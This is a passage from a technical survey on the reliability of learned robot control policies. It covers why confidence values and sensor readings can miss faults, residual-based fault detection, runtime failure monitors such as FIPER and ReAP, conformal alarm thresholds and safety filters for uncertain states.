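| Property | Alone | Combined with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The policy responds identically to states that need different actions, but it can often slow down or gather more information. | A narrow region may leave no room for a cautious compromise, and over a long task damage can build up without affecting the observations. |
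| Long horizon | Small risks add up, but a stable loop corrects most errors and a wide margin absorbs the rest. | In a narrow region, a tiny risk per step can become a likely failure per run. Costly failures make the permissible risk per step smaller still. |
| Narrow safe region | An accurate policy with good sensors can stay inside, and short tests soon expose an inaccurate one. | Hidden disturbances cause deviations that the policy cannot correct in time, and a long task makes rare large deviations likely. |
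| Costly errors | Stopping pays even at a low probability of failure, which is manageable if stopping is safe and the probability is known. | The required failure rate can be too low to test, and hidden state makes it hard to estimate the current risk and decide when to stop. |

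## Why neither the policy nor its sensor readings raise an alarm

Stopping helps only if something signals the danger in time, and a learned controller can fail to do so for three reasons. The policy may have no output that indicates uncertainty. If it does provide a confidence value, that value usually measures how closely an action agrees with the training data, not whether the action is safe. The sensor readings may also contain no trace of the fault, in which case no monitor that relies on them alone can detect it.

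### A policy always outputs an action

The last layer of a policy turns any input into an action. Some networks output a number directly, such as a steering angle. OpenVLA instead assigns a probability to every discrete value, or bin, for each of its seven action dimensions. The probabilities for each dimension sum to one whatever the camera image shows, so some bin always comes out highest and the arm executes it. Even equal probabilities would produce a movement, unless a programmer had added a rule for that case.

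Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LIBERO-PRO*, using LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks for robot arms. One instruction was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in a basket. When the team removed the bottle, the arm still reached for its usual place and grasped the air. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. These two cases are only illustrations, but the success rates are consistent with them. Policies that score above 90% on the standard tasks dropped to zero once the object had moved far enough from its usual place.

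The same thing can happen halfway through a task. *FocusVLA* (2026) shows a policy that dropped an object, did not try to pick it up again, and then made the placing motion at the target with an empty gripper.

Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made familiar objects heavier and signalled the change in the instruction or the image. For example, a 16.5 g mug became a 186.1 g mug full of coffee. Across 23 tasks, the six policies generally lifted the heavier objects much as they had the originals, and they succeeded less often. Three policies did move differently, but they were responding to the new wording or the changed pixels. People lift heavier objects more slowly, but none of the policies did.

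Designers can build a network whose action probabilities flatten out in unfamiliar states, but an ordinary network does not do this. *XQCfD* (2026) describes the behaviour of neural networks outside their training data as undefined and uses a special architecture to make the policy return to a uniform distribution there. The architecture is meant to improve exploration during training, so designers would still have to add an alarm that responds to the flat distribution.

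### What a confidence value measures

An imitator learns to give the expert's action a high probability, so a high probability means that the training data clearly favor one action in similar situations. It is weak evidence about whether the task can still succeed.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the chosen action bins and compared this average with the outcome of each run. For OpenVLA, confidence separated successful from failed runs best about halfway through the task. Towards the end, confidence in the two groups became similar again. Zollo and Zemel explain that after an irreversible failure the chance of success is zero, but the next movement may still be obvious. In one run, confidence fell sharply below a threshold well before the arm knocked over a wine bottle, but in another it fell below the same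 kind of threshold during a successful grasp.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) measured how well a policy's confidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has lower confidence than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Over 100 test runs, 42 of which failed, the unmodified OpenVLA scored 0.45, no better than chance. Retraining the policy on its own successes and failures to lower its confidence in failed runs raised AUROC to 0.73, while average task success fell from 58% to 55%. Confidence can therefore help predict failure if the policy is trained on outcomes, but this requires failed runs, which may be expensive or dangerous to collect on a real machine.

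Many newer policies generate continuous movements by flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers into an action. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLAConf* that these policies provide no action probabilities. Their experiments also show that a well-calibrated confidence value can fail to indicate which runs will go wrong. A confidence value is calibrated if runs with a stated confidence of 90% succeed 90% of the time. A policy that succeeds in 91% of its runs could therefore report 91% every time and be almost perfectly calibrated. In their tests, a constant guess of this kind had a calibration error of 0.017, compared with 0.062 for a score that they trained to predict success. But the constant guess had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, while the trained score reached 0.88.

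Reinforcement learning gives even less reason to treat a narrow spread of actions as a sign of safety. If the policy receives the full state, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so training for reward alone tends to push all the probability onto one action. Many algorithms counter this with a bonus for randomness, weighted by a coefficient α. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected future reward. If Q is 1 higher for one of two actions, the policy picks that action 73% of the time when α is 1 and 99.995% of the time when α is 0.1. The policy's apparent confidence therefore depends on a setting the designer chose, and it can change without any new information about the machine.

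The critic's value estimate is also an unreliable guide to safety. In an example in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic overestimated the value of actions outside its data even at α = 0.1. The policy still learned the right behaviour because its narrow distribution rarely sampled those actions. A monitor that treated high value as a sign of safety would classify those actions as safe.

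Training statistics can look healthy too. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) lowered every reward by 1 during part of the training of the simulated robot Hopper. Final performance on the true reward was 30% to 42% lower than with normal training, yet training showed no numerical divergence or collapse. Corrupting the training signal only some of the time, at a rate of 0.3, produced no clear pattern.

Language models show a related overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that it follows from the objective itself when reinforcement learning rewards only the correctness of a whole answer. In robots, too, a high likelihood under the model does not guarantee that an action is safe.

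### Unfamiliar inputs and familiar failures

A monitor could check whether the current input resembles the training data instead of relying on the policy's confidence. This helps when unfamiliar inputs cause the failure, but it can miss failures on familiar inputs and raise false alarms when the policy succeeds on unfamiliar ones.

Both mismatches appear in an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, in which two simulated robots closed a box. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs, but a novelty check based on the policy's own image features rejected every run. With familiar boxes, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs, and the same check caught only a quarter of the failures. Two checks based on general-purpose image networks caught all the failures on familiar boxes but also rejected every success on unfamiliar ones.

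Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, attribute many failures on familiar inputs to small differences in the starting position and to compounding action errors. They therefore train a separate safety score on simulated runs, about 40% of which fail. The score combines resemblance to the demonstrations with whether the camera has the object in view and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. It estimates the lowest value this combination will reach during the rest of the run, because one lapse can ruin the task even if the other steps go well.

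Monitoring for erratic actions also misses many of these failures. In the Stanford experiments, a check on whether successive action plans agreed caught only 44% of the failures in which the policy steadily pursued the wrong course. With aliasing, a safe state and a dangerous one produce the same sensor readings, as with the child behind the parked van, so the policy's confidence, the novelty of its inputs and the consistency of its actions are the same in both.

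### A drifting sensor that looks like a harmless push

Better training might improve any of these signals. It cannot help when the readings themselves are the same with and without the fault. Suppose a controller must keep the position x of a machine within ±1. At each step it receives a reading y and moves the machine by −0.5y:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5 y(t) + d
y(t) = x(t) + b(t) + noise

Here d is a constant push from outside and b is the sensor's bias. The machine starts at x = 0, and the noise is small compared with 1.

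In the harmless case, d is 0.01 and b is zero. The machine settles around 0.02, where the average correction of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 cancels the push. The position and the readings both average 0.02, far from the limit.

In the dangerous case, d is zero but the bias starts at zero and grows by 0.01 per step. Let z = x + b, which is the position the sensor indicates before noise. Adding b(t+1) = b(t) + 0.01 to the first equation gives

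z(t+1) = z(t) − 0.5 y(t) + 0.01
y(t) = z(t) + noise

These are the equations of the harmless case with z in place of x. The starting value and the noise are the same, so the sequences of readings and actions have the same distributions in both cases. The readings average 0.02 and the actions −0.01. But the true position is now z − b, which averages 0.02 − 0.01t. With no push to cancel, the actions move the machine in the negative direction on average, and it leaves the safe region after about 102 steps.

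| Step | Average reading, both cases | Average true position, constant push | Average true position, drifting sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.48 |
| 102 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −1.00 |
| 150 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −1.48 |

A monitor that receives only the readings and the actions gets data with the same distribution in harmless and dangerous runs. If it sounds an alarm in 5% of the harmless runs, it also sounds one in 5% of the dangerous runs. Making it sensitive enough to catch every drift would also make it stop every harmless run. A larger network or a longer memory would make no difference. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) treats the general case, in which an attacker chooses the false readings. If their distribution matches that of normal operation, no detector does better than a random guess.

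The readings also don't change the odds between the two explanations. If engineers believe beforehand that one such pattern in a thousand comes from a drifting sensor, the probability is still one in a thousand after 100 steps. With the earlier costs of 1 for a stop and 10,000 for a failure, that probability justifies stopping, but it comes from the engineers' knowledge of the sensor, not from the monitor's measurements.

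Learned controllers have trouble with sensor bias, which does not average out over time as random noise does. *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025) tested a reinforcement learning policy that turns a satellite using gyroscope readings. The policy coped with random noise of 0.1 degrees per second but performed badly when the gyroscope had a constant error that differed between training episodes. With a drifting gyroscope, it worked only after the researchers reduced the drift parameter to 0.0001 degrees per second.

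### Residual tests

Engineers were detecting faults long before learned controllers existed, usually by comparing each reading with a model's prediction. A Kalman filter already computes this difference, called the innovation or residual. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives the test for a single sensor. It squares the innovation and divides by the variance S that the filter expects:

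(y − C x̂)² / S

If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 6.63 in only 1% of readings. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends such a limit for rejecting gross errors, and a moving average of the same number for detecting slow degradation. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) monitors the sequence of innovations to detect gradual drift and constant bias.

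A single reading reveals little in this example. Suppose the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, small random disturbances also act on the machine, and the filter corrects its estimate by a fifth of each innovation. Without a push or drift, the innovations average zero and have a standard deviation of about 0.11. A steady push or drift of 0.01 per step raises their average to 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05, but the share of readings above the 1% limit rises only to 1.8%. The average of the first hundred innovations is more than four standard errors from zero, so an engineer who tracks it will notice that something has changed. But a push and a drift change the average by the same amount, so the engineer cannot tell from it whether the cause is harmless.

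*AMZ Driverless* (2019) reports that the chi-squared test used on a driverless racing car worked flawlessly for sudden outliers but detected sensor drift only after a long time, when the error was already large.

A residual test can also pass a machine that is failing in a predictable way. A stalled robot's readings closely match the prediction that it will stay where it is. The multi-robot study therefore adds a separate check that flags a robot whose rate of progress stays below a threshold for several samples in a row.

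*Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests another response to a suspected bias: adding it to the state and letting the filter estimate it. Whether this works depends on whether the system is observable, meaning that its readings and actions over time determine its state. In the example, the readings determine only the sum of the position and the bias, and the sum of the push and the drift per step. Infinitely many combinations produce the same sums, so the filter cannot separate them. If its model allows for drift, its calculated uncertainty about the true position will keep growing, but the controller will stop in response only if the designer has chosen to make it do so. The method in the multi-robot study instead suspends new fault declarations when uncertainty is high and marks the data as temporarily uninformative.

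### What separates the two cases

A second sensor separates them if it does not drift in the same way. If it has the same noise as the first, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of 0.14 and an average that grows by 0.01 per step. By step 50, halfway through, the average difference is 0.5, about 3.5 standard deviations. Two sensors show that one is wrong but not which one. The drift check on the racing car needs more than two measurements of the same quantity to work well.

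The extra sensor can measure a different quantity. *Real-Time Kinematics-Based Sensor-Fault Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) links sensors of different kinds through the equations of motion. In one scenario, an accelerometer began to drift at 30 seconds, and the mismatch grew until it crossed the alarm threshold. In another, the radar became very noisy and all the checks failed together, which identified the radar as the faulty sensor.

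If the sensor's maximum drift rate is known, regular recalibration can keep the machine safe even when no monitor has identified a fault. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that the bias changes by at most 0.001 per step in either direction. Readings that average 0.02 would still leave the cause uncertain, but the average position could not reach either limit before about step 980. Recalibrating every 500 steps would therefore leave plenty of room for noise.

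No sequence of extra pushes can distinguish the two cases, because each push adds the same term to the equation for x in the harmless case as to the equation for z in the dangerous one, and the readings respond identically. A test action has to change d itself or bring the machine to a known position. If the suspected push comes from a sloping floor, turning the machine round reverses it and changes the average reading from 0.02 to −0.02, whereas with a drifting sensor the average stays at 0.02. The machine could also drive to a fixed stop at a known position, where the reading would be wrong by 0.6 after 60 steps of drift.

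Test actions are more useful when a fault changes how the machine responds. If an actuator has lost a tenth of its strength, the error in the predicted movement is a tenth of the commanded movement, so the fault is invisible while the machine is idle and easier to detect during large movements. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (Münster, Brøndt and colleagues, 2026) computes the actions that make such faults easiest to detect. The test adds up the evidence from successive innovations, and a quantity called the noncentrality parameter determines how likely it is to detect a given fault. If the machine starts from rest, doubling every action quadruples this parameter. When the engineer suspects one particular fault, using the full permitted action at every step is an optimal test. When several faults are possible, the method maximises the parameter for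 whichever is hardest to detect. A narrow safe region limits all such tests, because the actions that reveal a fault also move the machine.

For systems that move between distinct states, such as a valve that is open or shut, the corresponding property is diagnosability. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues defined it in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995). A fault is diagnosable if, within a bounded number of events after it occurs, every history that fits the observations contains the fault. Suppose a valve can stick shut and the log records only the commands to open and close it. The log then fits both a stuck valve and a working one, so the fault is undiagnosable. Adding a flow sensor makes it diagnosable, provided the pump runs and the controller keeps trying to open the valve. The drifting sensor fails the analogous test because the harmless push explains the same readings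 for as long as they continue.

Diagnosability requires a limit on how long diagnosis takes, but the diagnosis can still come too late for a fallback. In the drift example, a method that identified the fault at step 200 would meet the definition, but the machine would have left the safe region almost a hundred steps earlier.

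## Runtime failure monitors and how many failures they catch

In tests on robot arms, the better runtime monitors catch about 70% to 90% of failures and raise false alarms in 3% to 35% of successful runs. Many of their alarms come only after the task has gone wrong. None can detect a fault that leaves the readings unchanged.

### How FIPER computes its two scores

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor for diffusion and flow-matching policies. In the paper's tests, the policies output a chunk of 8 or 16 future actions at each decision, execute the first 4 or 8, and then observe again. FIPER needs no examples of failure. It computes one score from the observation and another from the actions, and raises an alarm only if both are unusually high.

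The observation score measures novelty by random network distillation. A target network has fixed random weights, and a predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on observations from successful runs. The predictor can match the target only on inputs similar to its training data, so the distance between their outputs grows when an observation is unfamiliar. Both networks receive the policy's internal encoding of the image instead of the pixels, which filters out visual details that don't affect the policy.

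For the action score, FIPER draws 30 to 256 chunks from the policy for the same observation and measures how scattered they are. At each future step, it divides the space of hand positions into cells, finds the share p of samples in each cell, and computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. The score is the sum of these entropies over all steps in the chunk.

Suppose 32 samples divide evenly between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right, with each group in a single cell. The entropy is then 1 bit. If all 32 samples land in different cells, the entropy is 5 bits. The variance could still be larger in the first case, even though the policy there has two clear plans and either would work.

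Both scores fluctuate from one decision to the next, so FIPER sums each over a sliding window of recent decisions. The main experiments used windows of 25 and 50 decisions. When Römer and colleagues shortened the window to a single decision, most successful runs triggered an alarm.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold from past runs without assuming any particular distribution of scores. In its simplest form, an engineer records the highest score in each of M successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among all M + 1. The engineer can therefore keep the chance of a false alarm on that run to at most δ by setting the threshold at the kth lowest recorded score, where k is (M + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. With 50 runs and δ = 10%, the threshold is the 46th lowest score,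 and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 in 51.

A strict limit on false alarms requires many successful calibration runs, because this rank exists only if the limit δ is at least 1/(M + 1), where M is the number of those runs. A 1% limit requires at least 99 runs, and with ten runs the lowest possible limit is about 9.1%. Römer and colleagues had ten calibration runs for each real-robot task and averaged their results over limits from 1% to 10%, so by this formula only the 10% limit had a guarantee on those tasks.

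The limit also applies to FIPER as a whole because a successful run triggers an alarm only if it exceeds both thresholds. A monitor that raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold can have up to twice the false-alarm rate.

The guarantee covers only successful runs, so a monitor that never sounds an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure. Bounding missed failures in the same way would require a sample of failures representative of future ones, which FIPER is designed not to need.

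Römer and colleagues also tried two thresholds that vary during a run. One is a conformal band, which follows the average score of successful runs and keeps the guarantee for the whole run. The other sets a separate limit for each time step and lacks that guarantee. If a successful run had an independent 5% chance of crossing the limit at each of 20 steps, it would cross at least once 64% of the time.

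### What FIPER caught

The team tested FIPER in five environments, three simulated and two real. To provoke failures, they changed block sizes, target positions, the shape of the pushed object, the rope's starting position and the chair's starting pose. The table shows the results with the step-by-step threshold. Alarm times are averaged over detected failures and given as a share of the longest permitted run.

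| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | Successful runs with an alarm | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting two blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |

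Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Guessing scores 0.5. FIPER averaged 0.78, and the best of four earlier methods averaged 0.69. Each environment counts equally in these averages, although two had only 20 test runs. With every run weighted equally, FIPER caught about 86% of failures and raised alarms in about 42% of successful runs. The team also chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results in these same environments, which probably raised all the methods' scores somewhat.

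In a separate comparison of thresholds, FIPER caught 91% of failures with the step-by-step threshold, which has no guarantee on false alarms, and raised alarms in 35% of successful runs. With the conformal band, which has one, it caught 72% of failures and raised alarms in 16% of successful runs, and the average alarm time rose from 30% to 47%. The 16% still exceeds the intended limit of 1% to 10%, mainly because many test runs took place under changed conditions that the guarantee doesn't cover.

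The perfect scores on the real robots are based on few failures. The pretzel test contained ten, and a monitor that misses a quarter of all failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

### Other warning signals

Sentinel, the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, checks whether a policy keeps to its plans. Successive action chunks overlap, so the policy plans the same moments twice. Sentinel's consistency score, STAC, measures how much the two sets of sampled plans differ and adds up the differences over the run. STAC needs data only from successful runs, but it can raise a false alarm when a policy that could go left or right commits to one side, because its plans then change abruptly. When Römer and colleagues reran STAC in their five environments, it caught 52% of failures and raised alarms in 17% of successful runs.

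The other part of Sentinel sends images of the run to a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. This can catch a policy that moves steadily without achieving anything, but it is slow. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) built their own video-questioning monitor around an eight-billion-parameter model. Its balanced accuracy was 0.71, and each check took 2.3 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 47 m in that time, more than the 35 m it needs to stop.

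FAIL-Detect estimates how likely the current observation would be in a successful run. Its flow-matching model, also trained only on successful runs, learns to turn random noise into encoded observations. FAIL-Detect then runs the model backwards on each new observation and uses the squared distance of the result from zero as the score, which is higher for unusual observations. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, it caught 55% of failures and raised alarms in 16% of successful runs.

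SAFE learns from failed runs too. A small network uses the internal features of a vision-language-action model to estimate the risk that the run will fail. This adds almost no computing time because the policy has already computed the features. However, each training label covers a whole run, so the normal early part of a failed run also counts as failure.

Park and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the most suspicious moment of each failed run with the most suspicious moment of a successful one. With OpenVLA on unfamiliar tasks, their monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for SAFE.

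*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast of what the proposed actions will do. It first trains a network to estimate the risk of failure from the current camera images. A second network takes an encoding of the current scene and the proposed actions, and predicts the encoding of the scene up to ten steps later. The first network then estimates the risk in that predicted scene. ReAP raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk is too high, so it can warn before the arm moves. The actions contribute to its accuracy, since replacing them with zeros and retraining the second network lowered balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.60. Like SAFE, ReAP needs recordings of failures. For the simulated household tasks, it learned from 300 runs.

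TAIL-Safe, the learned safety score by Ahmed and Begum, can also correct the policy. Its score Q for a state s and action a follows the rule

Q(s, a) = min(h(s, a), γ × Q(next state, next action))

where h is the present safety margin and γ a discount factor. If the margins over the next four steps are 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5 and γ is close to 1, Q is about −0.1. When Q approaches zero, the program adjusts the proposed action in the direction that raises Q fastest, which makes TAIL-Safe partly a safety filter.

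Ahmed and Begum collect the failures by running the policy about 500 times per task in a visual replica of the workspace, which takes about 20 minutes to build from 100 photographs. In two real tasks with a robot arm, policies that had failed under disturbances succeeded consistently with the correction. The assurance is empirical and applies only while objects remain visible and stay within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their usual positions. The correction also assumes that the slope of the learned score points towards safety.

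Liu and colleagues reran several of these monitors on the same 150 simulated household runs of π0, a vision-language-action policy. Sixty of the runs failed. The last column shows the average gap in time between the first alarm and the onset of failure, as a share of the run's length, for detected failures only.

| Monitor | Signal | Learns from | Balanced accuracy | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
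| STAC (part of Sentinel) | Agreement between successive plans | Successes | 0.578 | 8% before onset |
| FAIL-Detect | Likelihood of the observation | Successes | 0.862 | 10% after onset |
| FIPER | Novelty and scattered actions | Successes | 0.866 | 18% after onset |
| SAFE | Internal features of the policy | Both | 0.869 | 2% after onset |
| ReAP | Current and predicted images | Both | 0.865 | 5% before onset |

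Four of the five monitors are about equally accurate and differ mainly in timing. The ranking also depends on the policy. With OpenVLA, FIPER scored 0.81, ReAP 0.77, SAFE 0.69 and FAIL-Detect 0.53. Every comparison here comes from a team testing its own monitor, which ranks first on that team's main measure.

### How many alarms are real

When failures are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is good. Suppose 1% of runs fail, and a monitor catches 91% of failures but also raises alarms in 5% of successful runs. The 5% is an assumption, much lower than FIPER's actual rate. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 fail, and the monitor catches 91 of them. It also raises false alarms in 495 of the 9,900 successful runs, so about 16% of its 586 alarms are real. If one run in 1,000 fails, the share falls to about 2%.

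The next table repeats this calculation with measured rates. The ReAP figures come from a single training run at one threshold setting.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs with an alarm | Real alarms if 1% of runs fail | Real alarms if 0.1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 91% | 5% | 16% | 1.8% |
| FIPER, step-by-step threshold | 91% | 35% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| FIPER, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
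| ReAP with π0 | 85% | 3% | 20% | 2.5% |
| ReAP with OpenVLA | 83% | 28% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The false-alarm rate in the best row comes from only three false alarms in 90 successful runs, so the true rate could be more than twice as high. Failures are common in the benchmark tests, so the scores don't show how a larger share of alarms would be false if failures were rare. If half of all runs failed, 72% of FIPER's alarms would be correct even with the step-by-step threshold.

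If one run in 1,000 fails and a monitor catches 91% of failures, it could raise false alarms in no more than about 0.09% of successful runs for half its alarms to be real. A conformal guarantee of that false-alarm rate would take about 1,100 successful calibration runs, and conditions would have to stay the same after calibration.

How much false alarms matter depends on the response to them. With the earlier stopping threshold of 1 in 10,000, stopping is worthwhile even if only 0.3% of alarms are real, provided the stop is safe and prevents the failure. But with FIPER's step-by-step threshold and one failure per 1,000 runs, a human supervisor would have to check about 380 false alarms for every real one and might well start to ignore them.

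Missed failures also limit reliability. If 1% of runs fail and the fallback rescues every run with an alarm, a monitor that catches 91% of failures still leaves nine in 10,000 runs. Reducing that to one would require catching 99%. By the rule of three, engineers would need to test the monitor on about 300 failures without a miss to support a claim of that catch rate.

### Whether the alarm leaves enough time

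The detection times above don't directly show whether an alarm leaves enough time for the monitor's computation and the fallback. FIPER's average alarm comes at 30% of the maximum run length. In the RESCUE runs that the policy could still have completed by continuing, the median last recoverable point came at 20%. The robots and tasks differ, so these figures don't establish that FIPER's alarms come too late, but an alarm at 30% is not necessarily early.

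Measuring from the onset of failure is more informative. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model estimate the onset from images of each failed run, so their reference times are approximate. With OpenVLA, ReAP's first alarm came on average 8% of the run before the onset, or about 43 of 535 frames, while FIPER's came 49% of the run after it. That comparison may be unfair to FIPER, because OpenVLA normally outputs one fixed action and the team had to generate artificial variation for FIPER's action score. With π0, which needed no such adaptation, FIPER's first alarm still came 18% of the run after the onset.

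A positive average lead can also be misleading. The average excludes missed failures, and very early alarms can offset late ones. The visible onset may come after the point of no return, so an alarm that precedes it may still be too late. A monitor can also be early because it raises an alarm in nearly every run. STAC's 8% lead with π0 came with alarms in about 78% of successful runs.

Monitors are often more accurate when they wait longer before raising an alarm. In one test, Liu and colleagues trained SAFE with two kinds of label for failed runs. A constant label of 1 gave a balanced accuracy of 0.80, but the average alarm came 93% of the way through the run, with missed failures counted as alarms at 100%. With a label that rose steadily from 0 to 1, the average alarm came earlier, at 64%, but balanced accuracy fell to 0.69.

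Run length can also reveal whether a run failed, because successful runs end early while most failed runs continue until the time limit. Römer and colleagues found that scores summed over a whole run identify failures mostly by this difference. FIPER's sliding windows should prevent this, but in the chair task both windows cover the entire run, because no run lasts more than 22 decisions. FIPER's time-varying threshold only partly corrects for run length, because few successful runs remain for comparison once most have ended.

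Computing time matters more for fast machines. On the same hardware, one FIPER check took 225 milliseconds, including 67 for the policy itself. A car at 20 m/s travels 4.5 m in that time. ReAP's check of the current image took 10 milliseconds and its forecast added 14 to the policy's own time. On the real robots, Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms without letting them change the robots' movements, so their experiments measure detection but not whether a fallback could have used the warning.

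### Monitors in unfamiliar conditions

Monitors tend to become less accurate under the same changes that make policies fail. Liu and colleagues trained six monitors on seven household tasks, then calibrated and tested them on three others. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.68. ReAP scored highest, at 0.68, compared with 0.77 when it was trained on all the tasks. Park and colleagues tested monitors on a real robot arm moving cubes. SAFE's score fell from 0.99 on familiar tasks to 0.80 on unfamiliar ones, while the score of their own monitor fell from 0.97 to 0.91.

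One remedy is to include likely changes in conditions in the monitor's data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) collected extra runs with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions, then used them to train and recalibrate SAFE. They measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of failures caught and the share of alarms that are real, and averaged it over a wide range of threshold settings.

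| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every setting. With π0 on the real robot, however, both scored lower than a monitor that always predicts failure. That monitor scores well because more than half the test runs failed, though it would be useless in practice. The low scores still show that the trained monitors missed many failures at typical settings. They had little training data, with only 76 runs in SAFECAST's training set for this policy.

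Including both visual and language changes worked better than including either alone. With OpenVLA in simulation, the best F1 score was 0.96 with both and 0.92 with only visual changes. Rajaprakash and colleagues caution that performance may still fall under unanticipated changes, and that the extra runs do not restore the conformal guarantee.

### Whether the tests include confident failures

FIPER assumes that a failing policy meets unfamiliar observations and produces scattered actions, and it scores both. A policy that decisively makes a wrong movement in a familiar scene triggers neither score. Most failures in its tests followed deliberate changes to the scene, which favours a monitor that measures novelty, but roughly 180 of the 800 simulated failures happened under familiar conditions. Both scores were higher on average in those failures than in successful runs under changed conditions,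 but the averages don't show how many individual failures looked normal.

With a constant threshold, FIPER caught 59% of failures when the alarm required both scores to be high and 93% when it required only one. So in about a third of failures, only one score crossed its threshold, or the two crossed at different moments. In the 7% that both rules missed, neither score crossed. With this threshold, requiring only one high score would also interrupt 57% of successful runs.

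Sentinel's tests come closest to measuring confident failures separately. Its consistency check missed more than half of the failures in which the policy steadily pursued the wrong course, so Sentinel also needs its slower check, which is based on questions about video.

Monitors trained on failed runs have an advantage with confident failures because they learn which situations and actions precede failure, regardless of how certain the policy is. When OpenVLA rotated the gripper too far while grasping in one household run, ReAP's image check stayed below its threshold, but its forecast of the action's effect raised an alarm. The forecast caught 17 of OpenVLA's 75 failures that the image check missed, and the image check caught 4 that the forecast missed. Both missed another 13, as well as 9 of π0's 60 failures. ReAP learned from failures of the same policies on the same tasks, so a new kind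 of confident failure could be harder to catch.

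## Safety filters and fallback controllers when the state is uncertain

An alarm helps only if a controller can act on it in time, so a safety filter combines the warning with a response. At every step, the filter checks whether the machine would still be recoverable after the action that the learned policy proposes. If it would not, a fallback controller's action replaces the proposed one. This can keep even a bad policy inside the safe region if the state is known exactly and the model of the machine is correct. When the state is uncertain, the same mistake about the state that led the policy to propose a dangerous action can also lead the filter to approve it.

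### Four ways to check an action

The braking car example shows how the main designs differ. Suppose now that the car's brakes respond instantly, so it needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, and that the filter checks ten times a second, which is every 2 m at that speed.

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, consists of a high-performance controller, a simple fallback that engineers have proved safe from a known set of states, and a switch between the two. The switch must act while the state is still inside that set. For the car, the fallback is full braking, and the set contains every state in which the gap is at least the stopping distance. The car may continue at full speed as long as the next gap will be at least 25 m, so the fallback takes over when the gap is between 27 and 25 m.

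Computing such a set in advance is hard for a machine with many state variables, and harder still if the obstacles change daily. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids the problem by testing only the current state. The shield simulates one step of the learned policy and then up to N steps of the fallback. If the simulated fallback brings the machine safely to a state where it can remain indefinitely, the machine takes the policy's action; otherwise, it takes the fallback's.

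Hamilton-Jacobi filters use a function V that gives the smallest safety margin the machine will ever reach if it takes the best possible actions from now on:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here ℓ(s) is the present margin and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. If the margin is the car's gap, V is about 9 m at a gap of 34 m and −5 m at a gap of 20 m, where a collision is already unavoidable. The policy keeps control while V is positive. Otherwise, the filter picks the action that leads to the state with the highest V. Engineers also use V to prove systems safe in advance, but they can compute it exactly only for machines with few state variables.

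A control barrier function h is positive inside a region where the machine can stay, and the filter limits how fast h may fall. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, uses the version for discrete steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state)

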